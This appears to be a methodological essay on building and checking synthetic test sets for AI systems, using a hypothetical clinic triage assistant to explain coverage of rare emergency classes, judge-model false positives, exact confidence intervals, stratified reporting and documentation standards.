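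The grid revealed failures that ordinary accuracy had hidden. BERT, a language model widely used at the time, correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% of benchmark sentences containing a negation. But it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Three commercial systems failed on 90% to 100% of these. The benchmark had many negations, so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

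Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates for producing cases found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs found rose only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

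CheckList can't directly address labelling errors, as its developers acknowledge. This matters little when a person writes a template and knows the right answer for every case it produces, but much more when a language model freely writes thousands of items.

### Seven checks for each class

A checklist for synthetic data therefore has to cover the items themselves.

| Check | What the developers inspect | What counts as failure | What follows |
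|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Whether each item really describes the scenario | It belongs to another class or to none | Relabel or remove it |
| Number | Items left after the membership check | Fewer than a minimum set in advance | Generate or collect more |
| Expected answer | The response that will count as correct | It is wrong, or experts disagree about it | Correct it, or set the item aside |
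| Variation | The people, causes and circumstances in the items | Most items reword a few situations | Request the missing situations by name |
| Difficulty and wording | Whether real users would write like this | The items make the answer obvious | Rewrite them using incident reports |
| Origin | The record of each item's prompt, model and sources | Nobody can trace the item, or it copies training data | Replace it |
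| Expert review | The whole class, including what it lacks | A domain expert finds a serious error or gap | Revise the class and repeat the checks |

The minimum number of items can be fairly low if they only need to show that a class is present, but supporting a claim about how well a system handles the class requires more.

An item can mention a scenario without being an example of it, which makes wrong labels easy to miss. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had people check test queries meant to be about self-harm, and 2% concerned mental health in general. An average like this can hide a class with many wrong labels. *FormalRx* (2026) had people check 200 synthetic mathematical statements, each labelled with one of 28 kinds of error and sampled in proportion to class size, and they found 98% of the labels correct. The sample averaged about seven statements per class, with fewer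 for rare classes, so the four wrong labels could include every statement sampled from a rare class. Checking a fixed number from each class would avoid this.

Developers can set the expected answer before or after the text exists. Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, had two kidney specialists sort 150 finished messages by urgency. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes the opposite order for legal messages, in which code sets the answer from a structured description before the text is written. Setting the answer first makes the answers consistent, but the text may not match the description. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) warns that the labels of generated text often don't match it, so someone still has to check the text against its labels.

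A model can help with that comparison, but developers shouldn't measure its reliability only on mistakes they have planted. Davidson and colleagues tested Simula's answer checker on mathematics problems. It improved accuracy both on answers they had deliberately corrupted and on the model's own answers, but it was less effective on the latter.

Variation is a property of the whole class, so scoring items one at a time doesn't measure it. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) had a judge model score 16,000 synthetic patent texts and notes that near-identical texts could each score well. A better check is to tabulate the factors in the scenario list, such as who is writing and which drug they took, across the whole class. *Narrow Decision Models* adds the requirement that a simple classifier that sees only surface features, such as length or a particular phrase, must not predict the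 label better than chance. If every overdose message were twice as long as the others, an assistant could pass the test by using length alone.

Realistic difficulty is harder to judge. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), a guide for practitioners, warns that synthetic data in medicine, law and emergency response often lack subtlety and edge cases. One solution is to plan each item's difficulty. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues wrote 50 case descriptions in 10 categories. The set included clear emergencies, borderline cases, and atypical cases with misleading cues.

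A record of origin lets developers find every other item that came from a faulty prompt. *Poplar* (2026), a system for generating pictures of people, stores the prompt, taxonomy version, generation settings and inspection result for each picture. Such records are far from standard. *VIDS* (2026) scored four public medical imaging datasets on how well they documented the origin of their contents, and the average was 0.4 out of 5.

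### How an absent class can look well covered

People can read a few hundred messages but not a few hundred thousand, so developers often use a judge model to decide which messages belong to each class. Suppose a judge recognises 99% of overdose messages and wrongly accepts 1% of all other messages. The table shows the results it would give for a dataset of 10,000 messages.

| True overdose messages | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Reported total | Share of reported messages that are real |
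|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | about 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 198 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 1,080 | 92% |

The judge is right about 99% of the messages in every row. Its count is good enough for most purposes when a class has 1,000 members, but when a class is rare, almost all the messages it counts are mistakes. If the dataset has no overdoses, the developers still see a count of about 100 and conclude that the class is well covered. They also can't reliably tell a count of 110 from a count of 100, because the number of wrongly accepted messages typically varies by about 10 by chance.

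Having the judge pick a single class for each message reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If it picks wrongly for 1% of messages and the mistakes spread evenly over the other 19 classes, each class gains about five messages that don't belong there. In the clinic's original test set, overdose and sepsis would each appear to have about five messages, the same as the number of real stroke messages. In practice, mistakes tend to fall in similar classes, so some empty classes would gain many more than five and others none. Simula's coverage measure is especially vulnerable to these mistakes because it counts a node as covered when a model assigns even one item to it.

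When a scenario is rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about many of the cases it reports. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are of such content, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views will be wrong about roughly half of the cases it reports. They therefore adjust their prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

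### How often judge models are wrong

Measured error rates are often much higher than 1%. The study closest to the clinic's problem is *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 read clinical notes written by another model and decided whether each gave the patient a particular diagnosis, such as depression or HIV. A person labelled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 missed no diagnosis, but 19 of the 51 it reported were false.

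Those figures imply that GPT-5 wrongly accepted about 7% of the notes without the diagnosis. At that rate, an absent class would seem to have about 700 members in a dataset of 10,000. Most of a clinic's messages would probably be easier to rule out than these notes, which were about patients with sensitive conditions. But in 15 of the 19 false reports, GPT-5's only evidence was symptoms, and the same mistake could put a message about a sleepy relative among the overdoses.

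Error rates also vary greatly between classes. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models vote on which of 20 security risk categories, if any, described each of 6,639 incidents. The share of assigned incidents that really belonged in a category ranged from 13% for attacks on stores of embeddings to 93% in the best categories. The models did worst where neighbouring categories had similar definitions.

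Another classifier in the same analysis assigned every incident to one of the 20 categories, although about 38% of the human-checked incidents belonged to none of them. A judge should therefore always have a "none of these" option. It may still use that option too rarely. One of the newer models that Lambros and Wilson tested recognised only about half of the incidents that belonged to no category.

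Some judges make the opposite mistake and miss examples that are present. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared language models' labels for Bengali social media posts with people's. The models missed about 80% of hateful posts and 75% of sarcastic ones, usually by giving them a default label. This error is safer for a presence check because it makes a class look emptier than it is. The developers may generate some messages they didn't need, but they won't mistake an absent class for a covered one.

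### Correcting the count

The most dependable remedy is for a person to read every item that the judge assigns to a rare class. The judge in the table would label about 515 messages in the clinic's original test set as one of the five emergencies. At a minute each, a nurse could read them in under nine hours and would find five strokes, five heart attacks, five allergic reactions and no other emergencies. Ronaghi and colleagues did something similar after finding that symptom-only diagnoses were unreliable. They reviewed all 1,084 of them in the generated notes and overturned 890.

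Good records of origin make the review shorter. If the developers asked the generator for 60 overdose messages, they can start with those 60 instead of searching all 10,000. Suppose 41 of them describe an overdose. If the judge still accepts only 1% of the other 19, more than 99% of the messages it accepts will be real. But failed attempts at an overdose message will resemble real ones, so the judge may accept far more than 1% of them. If it accepts half, about 81% of the accepted messages will be real, which is still much better than 9%.

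A second judge can remove many false positives if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both judges have the error rates in the table and a message counts only when both accept it, an absent class appears to have about one member instead of 100, and a class with 10 members appears to have about 11, of which 91% are real.

Judges often misjudge the same confusing items, though. If the first judge wrongly assigns 100 items to an absent class and the second accepts 30% of them, the class still appears to have 30 members. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of language models to check translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel found 97.4% of the errors that a human expert had marked, but only 64.5% of the translations it flagged contained one. These percentages imply that it flagged about a third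 of the sound translations, so using several models didn't prevent overreporting. The second judge should at least come from a different model family, and it should not be the checker that guided the generator's revisions. *CasualSynth* (2026) warns that using one checker for both jobs can reinforce its mistakes.

Developers can also correct the count for known error rates, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

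corrected share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of true members that the judge accepts, and f is the share of other items that it wrongly accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate both from items that people have also labelled. In the example, a reported share of 1.1% becomes (0.011 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.1%, which corresponds to the correct count of 10 messages.

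This correction works for a rare class only if the developers know f very precisely. Suppose people label 5,000 messages that aren't about overdoses, and the judge wrongly accepts 50 of them. The estimate of f is 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 percentage points, or 28 messages in 10,000. The correction therefore can't distinguish 10 overdose messages in 10,000 from none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the formula becomes unstable with a weak judge, because r − f is then close to zero.

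The formula also can't correct the result of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge that missed most faults in conversations with customers, concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the conversations. Correction helps estimate the size of larger classes, but someone has to read the items to establish whether a rare class is present.

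### What documentation standards require

Current standards cover a dataset's origin and general quality better than its rare cases. Their general model is *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, labelling, intended uses and maintenance.

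A team at the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed a more detailed card for synthetic medical data. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) rates a dataset on seven criteria. "Coverage" refers to the dataset's diversity, with measures such as variance and entropy, and "consistency" compares quality across subgroups, which can include diseases. No field is specifically for rare cases. A developer could report them under consistency, but quality can't be compared for a disease with no items. The team also suggests combining the measures for each criterion into one score and counting coverage as "good" above a threshold. A dataset could pass that threshold without any cases of a rare disease, though the team recommends reporting the separate measures too.

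The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024) requires details of the source data, the method of generation, quality checks and known limitations. It doesn't require information about rare cases either. It mentions outliers only as an example of a "known issue", which could encourage people to treat a correct but unusual record as a defect.

*Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, guidance from Singapore's government, does cover rare cases. One of its seven dimensions is how much of the real data's variety the synthetic version keeps, including "rare events and outliers". Because the comparison is with the real dataset, it wouldn't reveal a class missing from both. Developers who use any of these formats could attach the results for each scenario class and list the missing classes under known limitations.

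### The clinic's checklist

Suppose the clinic's developers ask a language model for 60 new messages about each emergency and require at least 50 that pass the membership check. An emergency doctor then reads them all. Here are invented results for three of the emergencies.

| Check | Stroke | Overdose | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 58 of 60 belong | 41 of 60 belong; most others ask about storing tablets | 55 of 60 belong |
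| Number (at least 50) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Expected answer | Pass | Pass | Fail: 6 of 55 say "appointment this week" |
| Variation | Pass | Fail: 33 of 41 involve the same painkiller | Pass |
| Difficulty and wording | Fail: 49 of 58 use the word "stroke" | Pass | Pass |
| Origin | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Expert review | Pass, apart from the wording | Fail: no messages from relatives | Pass, once the answers are correct |
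| Next step | Rewrite the 49 messages | Add other drugs and writers | Correct the six answers |

All three classes would have passed a simple count of labels. Sepsis needs the least work, but its six wrong answers are the most dangerous fault in the table, because an assistant would lose marks for correctly treating those messages as emergencies and gain marks for telling the patients to wait.

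## Reporting results by scenario class

Once developers have checked the items in each scenario class, they can report the system's results one class at a time. Statisticians call this stratified reporting and call each class a stratum. The table shows the results by class for the clinic's original test set of 10,000 messages, on which the assistant made 312 errors.

| Scenario class | Share of real messages | Severity weight | Test items | Failures | Failure rate (95% exact interval) |
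|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 common classes, together | 99.5% | 1 | 9,985 | 300 | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) |
| Stroke | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 80% (28% to 99.5%) |
| Heart attack | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 80% (28% to 99.5%) |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 80% (28% to 99.5%) |
| Overdose | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | – | Not tested |
| Sepsis | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | – | Not tested |

A full report would give each of the 15 common classes its own row. It could also have a row for messages that fit no listed class, with their estimated share and the words "not tested". Writing "0 failures" instead would be accurate for untested cases such as overdose and sepsis, but many readers would take it as good news.

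Five stroke cases are too few to tell whether the assistant misses a third of strokes or nearly all of them, but they do show a serious problem that the average score of 96.9% didn't show.

### How many items a claim needs

The intervals in the table are exact, or Clopper–Pearson, intervals. The upper end is the failure rate at which so few failures would be just barely plausible. Suppose a system handles all n items in a class correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound:

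p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 items, the bound is about 26%. A system that fails on a quarter of overdose messages would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time. The bound is one-sided, which suits the question of how high the failure rate could be. The intervals in the table are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper end for 10 perfect results would be 31%.

The same formula gives the number of items needed to support a claim.

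| Claim (95% confidence) | Items needed with no failures | Items needed with one failure | Random messages needed to supply the first number, for a class at 0.1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 3 million |

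Severity can help decide which claim to make. If emergencies have a severity weight of 1,000 and make up 0.1% of messages, a 1% failure rate on them adds 0.01 to the average severity-weighted error per message, about a third of what the assistant's errors on common messages add. A clinic might reasonably accept a 1% chance of failure in each emergency, but probably not a 10% chance.

The smallest sample size in a row is enough only if the system is much better than the claim. If an assistant's true failure rate on overdoses is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of handling 299 of them without a failure, so developers who planned for exactly 299 usually couldn't make the claim even though it is true. Allowing one failure in 473 cases helps a very good system more. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, it raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

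All these figures assume that the items are independent draws from the class, but synthetic items often aren't. If 299 overdose messages are rewordings of 30 situations, and the assistant handles every version of a situation the same way, the 299 messages provide only as much evidence as 30. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

The interval also applies only to the kind of messages the generator writes. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise against including any synthetic images in test sets, because the methods that produce them use simplified models of real variation. That advice is hard to follow for a class with only three real examples, which developers may be unable to test without synthetic data. They can at least count real and synthetic items in separate columns, so that readers don't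 mistake 299 generated overdose messages for real cases.

### Random and stratified tests

Even a random sample of real use that looks large contains very few rare cases. In a stratified test, the developers decide in advance how many items to take from each class. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) measured the difference between these two approaches in *ProxyGuard*. Their method checks whether a substitute dataset, such as a synthetic one, supports a particular decision about real cases. The researchers fix their requirements first, then test them on real data they have kept sealed.

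One simulation required an error rate below 10% in a group that made up 2% of the population. The acceptable candidates had a true error rate of 4%. The table shows how often each kind of test classified them as acceptable, averaged over 5,000 runs with six candidates each.

| Total items tested | Items from the rare group, random test | Acceptable candidates recognised | Items from the rare group, stratified test | Acceptable candidates recognised |
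|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 on average | 0% | 250 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 20 on average | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 50 on average | 9% | 1,000 | 100% |

Exact bounds explain why the random test fails. Ruling out an error rate of 10% takes at least 29 items with no errors, and correcting for testing six candidates raises this to 46. Samples with about 10 or 20 items from the group are therefore too small. A sample with 50 is large enough if the candidate makes no errors, but a candidate with an error rate of 4% has only about a 13% chance of doing so.

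Stratified tests wrongly accepted at least one candidate at the 10% limit in 3% to 5% of runs, within the 5% that the method allows. The table leaves out the screening needed to find enough real cases for these tests. Mahato and Dhungana point out that finding 500 real members of a 2% group may mean screening about 25,000 records. For a class that makes up 0.1% of traffic, it would mean screening about 500,000.

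### Putting the classes back together

A stratified test set has a different mix of cases from real use, so its raw average doesn't estimate accuracy in real use. Suppose the clinic's developers test 500 messages from each of the 20 classes, and the assistant again gets 97% of common messages and 20% of emergencies right. Its raw score is 77.8%, because emergencies make up a quarter of the test. Weighting each class's accuracy by its share of real messages gives the correct figure for real traffic, 96.6%.

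The estimate of overall accuracy is slightly less precise, but the developers get 500 examples of each emergency instead of about 10. If the common classes are equally frequent, its typical random error is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for a random sample of 10,000.

A class with no test items has no accuracy to weight. The developers can calculate the total twice, once as if the assistant handled every message in the class correctly and once as if it failed on all of them. The difference between the two totals is:

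uncertainty in accuracy = sum of the shares of the untested classes

uncertainty in expected cost = sum of share × severity weight over the untested classes

For overdose and sepsis together, accuracy is uncertain by 0.2 percentage points, which most people would ignore. But the expected cost is uncertain by 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.0 per message, which is more than 60 times the cost of all errors on common messages.

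The three tested emergency classes add more uncertainty because each has only five messages. Together they have 12 failures in 15 messages, which gives an exact interval of 52% to 96% for the failure rate. Including that interval puts the expected loss between about 1.6 and 4.9 per message. Dropping the untested classes and rescaling the other weights to get a single number assumes, without evidence, that the assistant does as well on overdoses and sepsis as on the average message it was tested on. If the developers tested 299 messages about each and found no failures, the two classes would add at most about 0.02 to the expected loss.

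### Testing many classes at once

With 20 classes, at least one will probably look bad by chance. If each class's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Holm's correction is a common remedy. For each class, the developers calculate a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the class were within its limit. They then go through the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 classes, they flag the first class if its p-value is below 0.05/20, the next if its p-value is below 0.05/19, and so on, and they stop at the first p-value that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

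A high failure rate remains significant after the correction even in a tiny class. If the limit is a failure rate of 5%, four failures in five stroke items have a p-value of about 0.00003, far below the corrected threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A moderate failure rate may not meet that threshold. For example, four failures in 20 items have a p-value of 0.016, which would be significant if only one class were tested, but not as the smallest of 20 p-values. Developers can respond to such a result by testing more items from that class, and keep the corrected test for their final claims.

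Whether to correct for testing many classes depends on the decision rule. If a developer blocks a release when any class shows evidence of failure, each extra class adds another chance of a false alarm, so a correction is needed. If the developer allows a release only when every class shows evidence of safety, no correction is needed. An unsafe system can then pass only if its failing class looks safe by chance. With each class tested at the 5% level, the probability of that is at most 5%, however many other classes there are.

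*Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) compared two kinds of rule on 50 test releases made of real records and known to be safe, with 54 checks per release. The first rule blocked a release on any evidence of a problem. It passed 13 of the 50 without Holm's correction and 47 with it. The second rule required evidence of safety and passed 46 with or without the correction. Under a tighter limit, it passed only 2 because some groups were too small to provide that evidence.

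### When checks on small groups reject good data

That comparison came at the end of a largely unsuccessful project. In November 2026 Tapre reported three attempts to build an automatic gate to check a synthetic table for privacy leaks before its owner released it. The gate ran attacks to identify whose records the generator had been trained on, scored each group separately, and blocked the table if the worst score was too low. Tapre tested it on releases with known answers, including a "clean" one made of real records unconnected to the training data.

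Each class needed a separate score because an overall score can miss a group that is completely exposed. One test release exposed every training record from a class that made up 3% of the data. In a table of bank customers, the attack identified all 741 of these records. The overall leak was only about 3%, so the release passed an overall check with a 5% tolerance.

The gate with separate scores caught this leak, but it also rejected clean data. The first version never passed the clean release in nine trials. The second left 6 to 14 checks unresolved each time, enough to block the release. Tapre then finalized a third version before testing it on five new splits of the data, and that version passed none of them.

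Small groups caused much of the trouble. If an attack hits 1% of people by luck, a group needs at least 49 members before a leak at the 5% tolerance is likely to produce even one hit. A clean group needs 152 members to pass 95% of the time. Groups need thousands of members when an attack succeeds about half the time by guessing common values. The third version also had groups of one or two people left over from merging small ones.

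Another of the gate's requirements was impossible to meet. The synthetic table had to cover 80% of a set of real records, but the coverage measure depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. The clean release was half as large as the real set, so even a perfect sample would have been expected to cover only a third of the real records. A size-matched control would have shown this before the test.

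Tapre is developing a commercial product with a gate of this kind, although the results are unfavorable to such gates. A separate implementation reproduced the 3% result and the minimum group sizes. The three failures come from only two tables, and an AI coding agent ran those tests, so other gates may do better. Tapre's advice to report groups below the minimum size as "not assessed", never as passed, also applies to the clinic's five stroke cases if the question is whether the assistant is safe.

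A class can also score well on a check because it is nearly absent. TVAE, one of the generators Tapre tested, produced between zero and two rare-class rows per release of 4,521 rows, compared with the roughly 136 expected from the class's 3% share. Its privacy score for that class averaged 97 out of 100. A reader who saw the score without the count would not know that the class had almost disappeared.

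Dividing even a very large dataset finely can leave some groups with too few cases. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) looked for groups of intensive-care patients for whom two mortality-prediction models differed in quality. The test data had about 50,650 patients and 158 groups chosen in advance. Of the 156 groups for which the calculation was possible, 57 had enough patients to detect a meaningful difference. That was true of 75% of groups defined by one feature, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

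Nine groups showed a clear difference, but only one of them, patients with cardiac diagnoses, was large enough to meet the study's standard. No group qualified as high priority under the full decision rule, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Simulations in the same study show why large-sample formulas are risky here. With 25 patients in a group and no real difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference 60.6% of the time, while its own approximation predicted 29.2%.

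### Classes chosen after seeing the results

A correction for 20 comparisons doesn't help if the developers looked at 200 groups and reported on 20. Mahato and Dhungana simulated a similar mistake with 20 candidate datasets, all of them inadequate. When researchers tested the best-scoring dataset on the same data they had used to pick it, they wrongly approved it 43.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% when they used fresh data.

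Developers sometimes discover scenario classes by grouping an assistant's errors. A group of ten messages that the assistant got wrong has a failure rate of 100% because it contains only errors. The group may be a real class, but the developers have to write or collect new examples of it before they can estimate how often the assistant fails on it.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) developed *meval*, a free toolbox for analysing medical imaging models. To limit this problem, it tests every eligible group and applies Holm's correction. It also compares each group only with a single opposite group, which takes 20 tests for 20 groups instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. For women under 25, the opposite group is people who aren't women and are 25 or over. This leaves out young men and older women, so a difference could be due to age, sex or both. For scenario classes, it is usually simpler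 to compare each class with a fixed limit on its failure rate.

The toolbox calculates its intervals for accuracy and similar measures by Wilson's method, which usually gives narrower intervals than the exact method. After 10 items with no failures, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 21%, compared with 26% for the exact method. If the true failure rate is 22%, there is an 8% chance that all 10 items pass and Wilson's bound is too low, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. Wilson's method is a reasonable choice for comparing many groups, but the exact interval is safer for a claim about a rare emergency.

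### Measures that change with the mix of cases

Some measures differ between classes even when the system works equally well on each. As with judge models, the share of flagged messages that are real emergencies falls when emergencies are rarer. Suppose an assistant flags 90% of emergencies and 1% of other messages. About 65% of the messages it flags are real emergencies at night, when emergencies make up 2% of messages, but only about 15% are by day, when emergencies make up 0.2%.

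Sutariya and Petersen found a similar effect in a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malignant lesions are, did not differ significantly between the groups.

Their second example shows why AUC alone isn't enough either. They tested a chest X-ray model on 1,757 images, chosen to include, where possible, at least 35 examples of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups. AUC for the label "no finding" was similar across groups. But at the model's threshold, it wrongly labelled sick patients "no finding" more often in some groups than in others. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it can miss differences in the errors that affect them at a given threshold.

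For each scenario class, a report should give the number of items and the number of failures at the threshold the system will use. The relevant failure is a missed case for emergencies, but may be a false alarm for common messages. If both kinds of error can occur in one class, they need separate columns.

### Pulling small classes toward the average

Statisticians often improve estimates for small groups by partial pooling, which moves each group's result toward the average of all groups:

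pooled rate = w × the class's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here v is the sampling variance of the class's observed rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across classes. A class with fewer items has a larger v, so its estimate moves closer to the average.

*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes that separate estimates can exaggerate differences between groups, especially when the groups are small. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations of clinical trials in which pooling substantially reduced the average squared error across subgroups.

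But pooling can improve the estimates on average while making the estimate for the subgroup that matters worse. Suppose the average failure rate is 5%, the true rates typically differ from it by 5 percentage points, and the assistant fails on 5 of 10 overdose messages. Then v is 0.025 and τ² is 0.0025, so w is about 0.09 and the pooled rate is 9.1%. A class in which the assistant failed half the time looks only a little worse than average. More data mostly solves the problem, since with 250 failures in 500 messages the pooled rate would be 42.5%. In practice, the developers would estimate τ² from the results. One extreme class would raise that estimate and weaken the pull toward the average, but perhaps not by much if the other 19 classes were similar.

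*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows when pooling hurts. The risk is greatest when a group already has a precise estimate or its true rate is far from the average. Replacing a class's estimated rate with the average reduces the expected squared error only if the squared distance between the class's true rate and the average is smaller than v, the variance of the class's own estimate. If the true failure rate for overdoses is 50%, the squared distance is 0.45², or about 0.20, which is eight times v.

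The classes where developers most need a warning are likely to be both small and far from the average, so it is safer to publish raw counts and exact intervals, with pooled rates only as an addition. Developers who do pool can group emergencies only with other emergencies, whose failure rates are more likely to be alike.

### The worst class, the total or the whole table

It is hard to compare versions of a system using a table with 20 rows, so developers often want one number. They can report the highest failure rate of any class or a severity-weighted total. The table below gives invented results for two new versions of the assistant on three classes, each of which makes up 0.1% of real messages. Stroke and sepsis each have a severity weight of 1,000, and requests for a letter about a ski-pass refund have a weight of 1.

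| Result | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on stroke | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate on sepsis | 0% | 10% |
| Failure rate on ski-pass letters | 10% | 60% |
| Worst class | 20% | 60% |
| Worst emergency | 20% | 10% |
| Expected cost from the three classes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Version C does better when the versions are compared on their worst class, and version D does better when they are compared on their worst emergency class. Their expected costs are almost the same. The worst-class result is a poor guide when it ignores severity, but it is useful when restricted to emergencies, because good results elsewhere then can't offset a poor result on an emergency class.

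The worst-class result is also very sensitive to chance. Suppose all 20 classes have a true failure rate of 5% and the developers test 20 items from each. There is about a 79% chance that at least one class will show a failure rate of 15% or more, and repeating the test would probably single out a different class. Adu Bonsu's rankings of patient groups from two separate parts of the data had a correlation of only 0.03. The two rankings used different measures, which may partly explain the low correlation, but it is still a reason not to read much into which group comes last. If any class is untested, the developers can't know which class is worst.

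The severity-weighted total includes all the classes and accounts for how common each one is. It is the right number for choosing the version that does the least harm overall, if people accept the weights. But it doesn't show that version C misses one stroke in five, which the clinic would want to know before deciding who should check the assistant's work.

The full table avoids both problems, and readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the total. However, it takes more effort to read than a single total. A practical compromise is to publish the table, set a maximum failure rate in advance for each severe class, and use the total, with its range, to choose among the versions that meet every maximum. An untested severe class should count as not meeting its maximum.

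### What model cards and medical rules require

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, testing and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and recommended reporting results separately for relevant groups and combinations of groups. This is close to a stratified report, but developers still decide which groups to list and can leave out a missing class.

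Model cards were briefly compulsory for some medical software in the US. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". This was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified electronic health records, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists the tool's intended population, known risks, training data, validation and performance among the attributes. A developer could apparently fill them in without reporting results for each kind of case.

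In October the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that ends the requirement on 28 December 2026. The office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some opponents argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee such tools, which seems right, since a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to study a table of failure rates.

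The FDA has asked for something closer to a stratified report, at least in pathology. According to Homeyer and colleagues, when it authorised the first AI software for that field in 2021, it expected developers to divide their test data into relevant subsets, such as patient groups and scanner types, so that they could determine performance separately for each. The product's label also had to state limitations of the test data, including subsets with too few samples, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an explicit statement that a subset was not tested.

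When Homeyer and colleagues were writing, the European Union's proposed AI regulation required test data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They found that neither the American nor the European rules clearly explained how to meet such requirements or check that a developer had met them.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts now that the federal requirement is ending. A hospital could also use the contract to ask for the number of test items and failures in each scenario class, and for a list of the classes the vendor didn't test.

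## Whether better coverage finds more failures

Listing, filling and checking scenario classes takes a lot of work. The main reason to do it is that a test with better coverage should find failures that a narrower test misses, or predict more accurately how a system will do in real use. Part of this is true by definition, because a test can't reveal a failure in a class it doesn't contain. But there is little direct evidence from synthetic data on whether tests with higher coverage scores find more failures in practice.

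### One more level of taxonomy

The most direct evidence comes from NodeSyn, a system Rashid and colleagues built to write test questions on sensitive subjects. A language model drafts the first two levels of a taxonomy, and experts correct them. A second model, fine-tuned on 2,576 expert examples, adds a third level of specific terms. The system then searches for published research on each topic, extracts the countries and groups of people it concerns, and writes questions from their point of view.

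The researchers put the questions to four unnamed mainstream chatbots. For medical advice, a failure meant answering without a warning that the chatbot is not a doctor. For self-harm, it meant an answer that a judge model rated harmful or risky. The table gives the average failure rate of the four chatbots.

| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
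| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.86% | 13.76% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.78% | 16.47% |

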